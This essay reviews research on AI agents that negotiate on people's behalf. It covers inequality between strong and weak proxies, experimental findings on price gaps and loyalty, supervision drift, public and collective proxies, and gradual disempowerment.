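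In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of advantage: having an agent at all, having a better one and having more of them. They think agents could widen or narrow existing gaps. A premium agent could get a rich patient through a hospital's bureaucracy faster, but a free agent could claim benefits for people who never finish the forms.

### Bargains too small to make today

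The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who affect one another could settle matters privately if bargaining were cheap, which it usually isn't. Suppose quiet mornings are worth $6 a week to Ruth, and using his leaf blower only in the afternoon would cost her neighbour $2 in inconvenience. A deal would leave them $4 better off together. But if the conversation costs each of them $5 in time and awkwardness, neither will start it. Their proxies might negotiate the deal for a few cents.

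*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) extends this idea to whole cities. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck's agent can pay a fee to drive past the home of a child with asthma, or take another route if that is cheaper. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and set a price for a factory's pollution.

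*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to markets. Economists have long known good ways to match workers with employers, but these require each side to rank all its options, which takes too much effort. A proxy could work out Ruth's ranking of 2,000 publishers from a description of what she likes. Agents could also ask awkward questions. If every applicant's agent routinely asks about maternity leave, employers learn nothing about any one applicant from the question.

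The two accounts differ on what would make agents loyal. Krier calls the agent a "fiduciary extension of yourself" but relies mainly on competition to keep it faithful. He expects switching agents to be very easy, so users would quickly identify and abandon one that exploited them. Shahidi and colleagues treat loyalty as an unsolved design problem. They distinguish the agents people bring with them from those a platform provides, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents. In a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) also imagines agents as "faithful representatives".

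Krier relies on automated escrow and reputation to enforce small deals, and on the courts when someone refuses to pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it cheaper to enforce contracts and check identities, but they consider both liability for agents' mistakes and the overall effect on welfare unsettled. Krier's assumption about loyalty seems the weakest part of the hopeful case, because the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that users may not notice a betrayal.

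When bargaining takes little effort, there can also be too much of it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI-written job applications can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. If 400 proxies apply for the autumn book within a minute, the publisher needs some way to choose. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current protocols let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none determines who gets it when many agents want it.

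### What a weaker proxy costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

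To measure the financial effect of these differences, the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with three weaker ones in 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount was 17.4%. Weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did as a seller, while weak buyers paid only about 2% more.

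Ruth sells her work, so the larger figure applies to her. On a $39,000 contract, a 9.5% loss is about $3,700. This is only a rough guide, because property dominates the averages and GPT-3.5 is far behind current models.

The weaker models also made mistakes that would hurt poor users most. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. A model of that size can run on a personal device. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent anchored on the user's device as her fiduciary, but an agent can be entirely loyal to Ruth and still be outbargained. Zhu and colleagues warn that consumers with small on-device models could lose steadily to merchants with large ones in the cloud.

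Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and got $100 to spend. The agents then traded in four parallel markets without asking anyone to approve a deal. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

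In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and the survey showed them both sets of results without naming the models. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A survey this small could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But Ruth would be less able to notice a loss than these participants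 were, because she would see only one result.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale, so people with Haiku probably couldn't have made up the difference that way. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that users' prompts did affect results. The participants in Anthropic's experiment were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a market full of companies might be much less friendly.

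Other experiments found gaps between models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the value agents created depended on how capable they were, although the most capable models took the longest to finish, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the most basic. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that a weak model may serve some principals better than others. The share of the gains it won varied with its principal's reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Stronger models won a steadier share. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 won between 44% and 50% of the gains in every price bracket.

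Better information doesn't reliably help. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that the better-informed side usually did worse. When only the seller had full information, the buyer's share of the gains exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 percentage points. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests one reason. Sellers' agents that knew the buyer's priorities tended to accommodate them without getting anything of equal value in return. So a deployer that spends more on market data for Ruth's proxy may not get her a better rate.

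### Loyalty and bargaining power

A strong, loyal proxy still has to work with what Ruth can offer. Suppose the least she would accept for a book is *m*, and the publisher's best alternative would cost it *C*. They can make a deal only if *C* is at least *m*. A proxy that wins a share *s* of the difference gets her

*m* + *s*(*C* − *m*).

The table assumes that her minimum is $30,000, that a weak proxy wins 30% of the difference and that a strong one wins 70%.

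| The publisher's best alternative | Ruth's fee with a weak proxy | Ruth's fee with a strong proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Another translator, for $39,000 | $32,700 | $36,300 |
| Software and a human editor, for $33,000 | $30,900 | $32,100 |
| Software alone, for $10,000 | No deal | No deal |

The strong proxy is worth $3,600 to her in the first case, $1,200 in the second and nothing in the third. Loyalty ensures that the proxy uses her bargaining power for her benefit, but doesn't increase that power.

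Current models don't always use the bargaining power they have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the negotiators' alternatives and the time pressure on them. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. This may help people with few alternatives for now, but developers have good reason to fix it.

### When institutions no longer need people

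The last row of the table is a small example of a much larger problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats these people badly risks strikes, lost revenue and disobedience, so it has a reason to listen to them besides their votes. If AI systems can do the work, institutions can neglect people with much less risk. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system tried to seize power.

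Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that advocate for people as one possible remedy. Loyal proxies would preserve some of the dependence on people that the paper describes. As long as the law requires Ruth's consent to a contract, the publisher has to satisfy her proxy, which may be harder to wear down than she is. Proxies could also object to planning applications that residents never find time to read.

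But the publisher depends on Ruth mainly for her work, and her proxy only makes decisions for her. If the publisher stops needing translators, her proxy's refusal gives her no more leverage than her own would. A strike that proxies organise overnight doesn't threaten an employer that doesn't need the strikers. Proxies could even reduce the need for people to take part. A council that can consult 10,000 proxies doesn't need residents to come to meetings, and those who stay at home may never learn how the council works.

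Votes and property give people influence that doesn't depend on their skills. Krier would have agents negotiate some community questions with equal weight for each person, regardless of wealth. He concedes, though, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, since nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign. He answers that public records and automated audits would make abuse more politically damaging. This assumes that people can still punish a government, which is the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink.

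It isn't clear how fast this is happening. Sharp and colleagues cite studies that found a broadly stable labour market but less hiring of junior staff in the industries most exposed to AI. Loyal proxies should help people get a fair return for what they can do as long as others need it, but proxies are a poor substitute for that need once it has gone.

### Why people may supervise less

Even a translator whom publishers need may gradually leave more of the bargaining to her proxy. Suppose 10% of translators let their proxies sign without asking, and they win 20% more work because publishers like quick answers. If translators copy one another each month in proportion to success, the ratio of unsupervised to supervised proxies starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 a month. After *n* months it is

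1.2ⁿ / 9,

which passes 1 in the thirteenth month. Most translators are then bound by contracts they haven't read, though each might have preferred a world in which everyone checked.

Some evidence suggests that speed helps. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, a quick reply helped a business much more than a good offer did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that agents captured 95.4% of the possible gains when time didn't matter, but lost 33.8% of them when later agreements were worth less. If each round reduces a deal's value by 10%, a proxy that waits one round for Ruth's approval needs a deal about 11% better to make up for the delay.

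Giving an agent more freedom doesn't always produce a better deal. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, because buyers' agents with generous budgets tended to accept any price they could afford. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned. A mistake like that should make people check more, but a missed offer leaves no such evidence, so people may stop checking for the losses that are hardest to see.

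None of these experiments followed people for months to see whether they checked less as they gained experience. In Project Deal, participants could not approve deals, yet 46% said they would pay for a similar service. They were trading used goods with $100 from their employer, so this is weak evidence about contracts that occupy someone for months. Anthropic itself says agents shouldn't operate without approval in this way in the real world.

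If people supervise less only because their rivals do, a rule that applies to everyone could help. Suppose every proxy had to wait a day before signing a contract worth more than $5,000. Ruth could then read her contract without losing it to a translator whose proxy signed at once.

### Public proxies and minimum standards

Krier suggests that governments or charities could fund basic agents, much as the state provides public defenders for people who can't afford a lawyer. He also considers vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, and an allowance of computing power that people could use as they choose. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled, as a matter of justice, to an agent good enough to be useful.

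Krier expects such agents to become very cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison holds only if extra spending soon stops making an agent better. Shahidi and colleagues think the gains from more computing power will diminish, but they also think prices could still rise when more is at stake. Even a small advantage may be worth buying in a negotiation over a house, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

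Sharp and colleagues warn that a single government-backed provider of public proxies could lock users in and weaken competition. Such a provider would also have a conflict of interest whenever someone it represented was in dispute with the tax office. Vouchers for private proxies would reduce both problems, but people would have to choose a good proxy, and Project Deal suggests that many wouldn't recognise one from its results.

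A minimum standard would make that choice safer. A regulator could require a proxy to get its principal at least 95% of what a leading model gets in the same trial negotiations. All three weak sellers in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues would have failed, with losses of 6.9%, 7.6% and 14.1%. But the standard would have to rise whenever the leading models improved, and it might rule out the small models that people can run themselves, leaving people with hosted proxies, which give them less control. Publishing each proxy's score seems better than banning the weaker ones, because Ruth could then decide whether more control was worth a slightly lower fee.

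*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability, but expresses doubt that the problem has an easy solution. Restricting agents this way could hurt Ruth. If the publisher kept its strong agent, her weaker proxy couldn't negotiate with it at all, and she might be better off with a poor contract than with none.

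Another approach is to give everyone the same starting budget. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to propose auctions in which agents start with equal budgets and bid for shared resources. This removes the advantage of wealth within the auction, though a better agent can still bid more skilfully. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues more generally that the design of agents should be mediated to promote social goals such as fairness. Fairness is better built into the rules of the market than into Ruth's proxy, because a proxy that gave up part of her fee to be fair to the publisher would no longer be loyal to her.

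### Collective proxies

A collective proxy could make the publisher's alternative more expensive, which a better individual proxy can't do. Suppose publishers need 40 translators this autumn and 400 are available. If 300 join a collective that refuses to work for less than 13 cents a word, the other 100 can do all the work and the collective has no power. If 380 join, the 20 outsiders can do only half the work, and publishers have to negotiate with the collective for the rest.

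Members also have reasons to mislead their own collective. Krier describes homeowners who each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept from a developer, after which software makes the developer a single offer at a common price. The homeowner whose figure sets that price can gain by overstating it, although Krier says that overstating doesn't increase anyone's payment. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $60,000 each, a tenth would accept $80,000, and the developer will pay up to $1 million in total. The lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $80,000. If the tenth homeowner claims to need $95,000, he gets $15,000 more and the developer pays $950,000 in total. If he claims $105,000, there is no deal. Krier would discourage high claims by taxing people on the price they name, but this would also penalise people who name a high price because they love their homes.

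A collective proxy owes loyalty to all its members, and they may want different things. If most prefer high rates and Ruth prefers steady work, the proxy can treat her impartially and still get her worse terms than her own proxy would have. Independent freelancers who agree on a minimum rate may also break competition law, so legislators might have to exempt them. The exemption would need limits, because a collective that included every translator could overcharge small publishers.

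Even that collective would have little power if software could translate the books well enough, because publishers could then manage without any of its 400 members.
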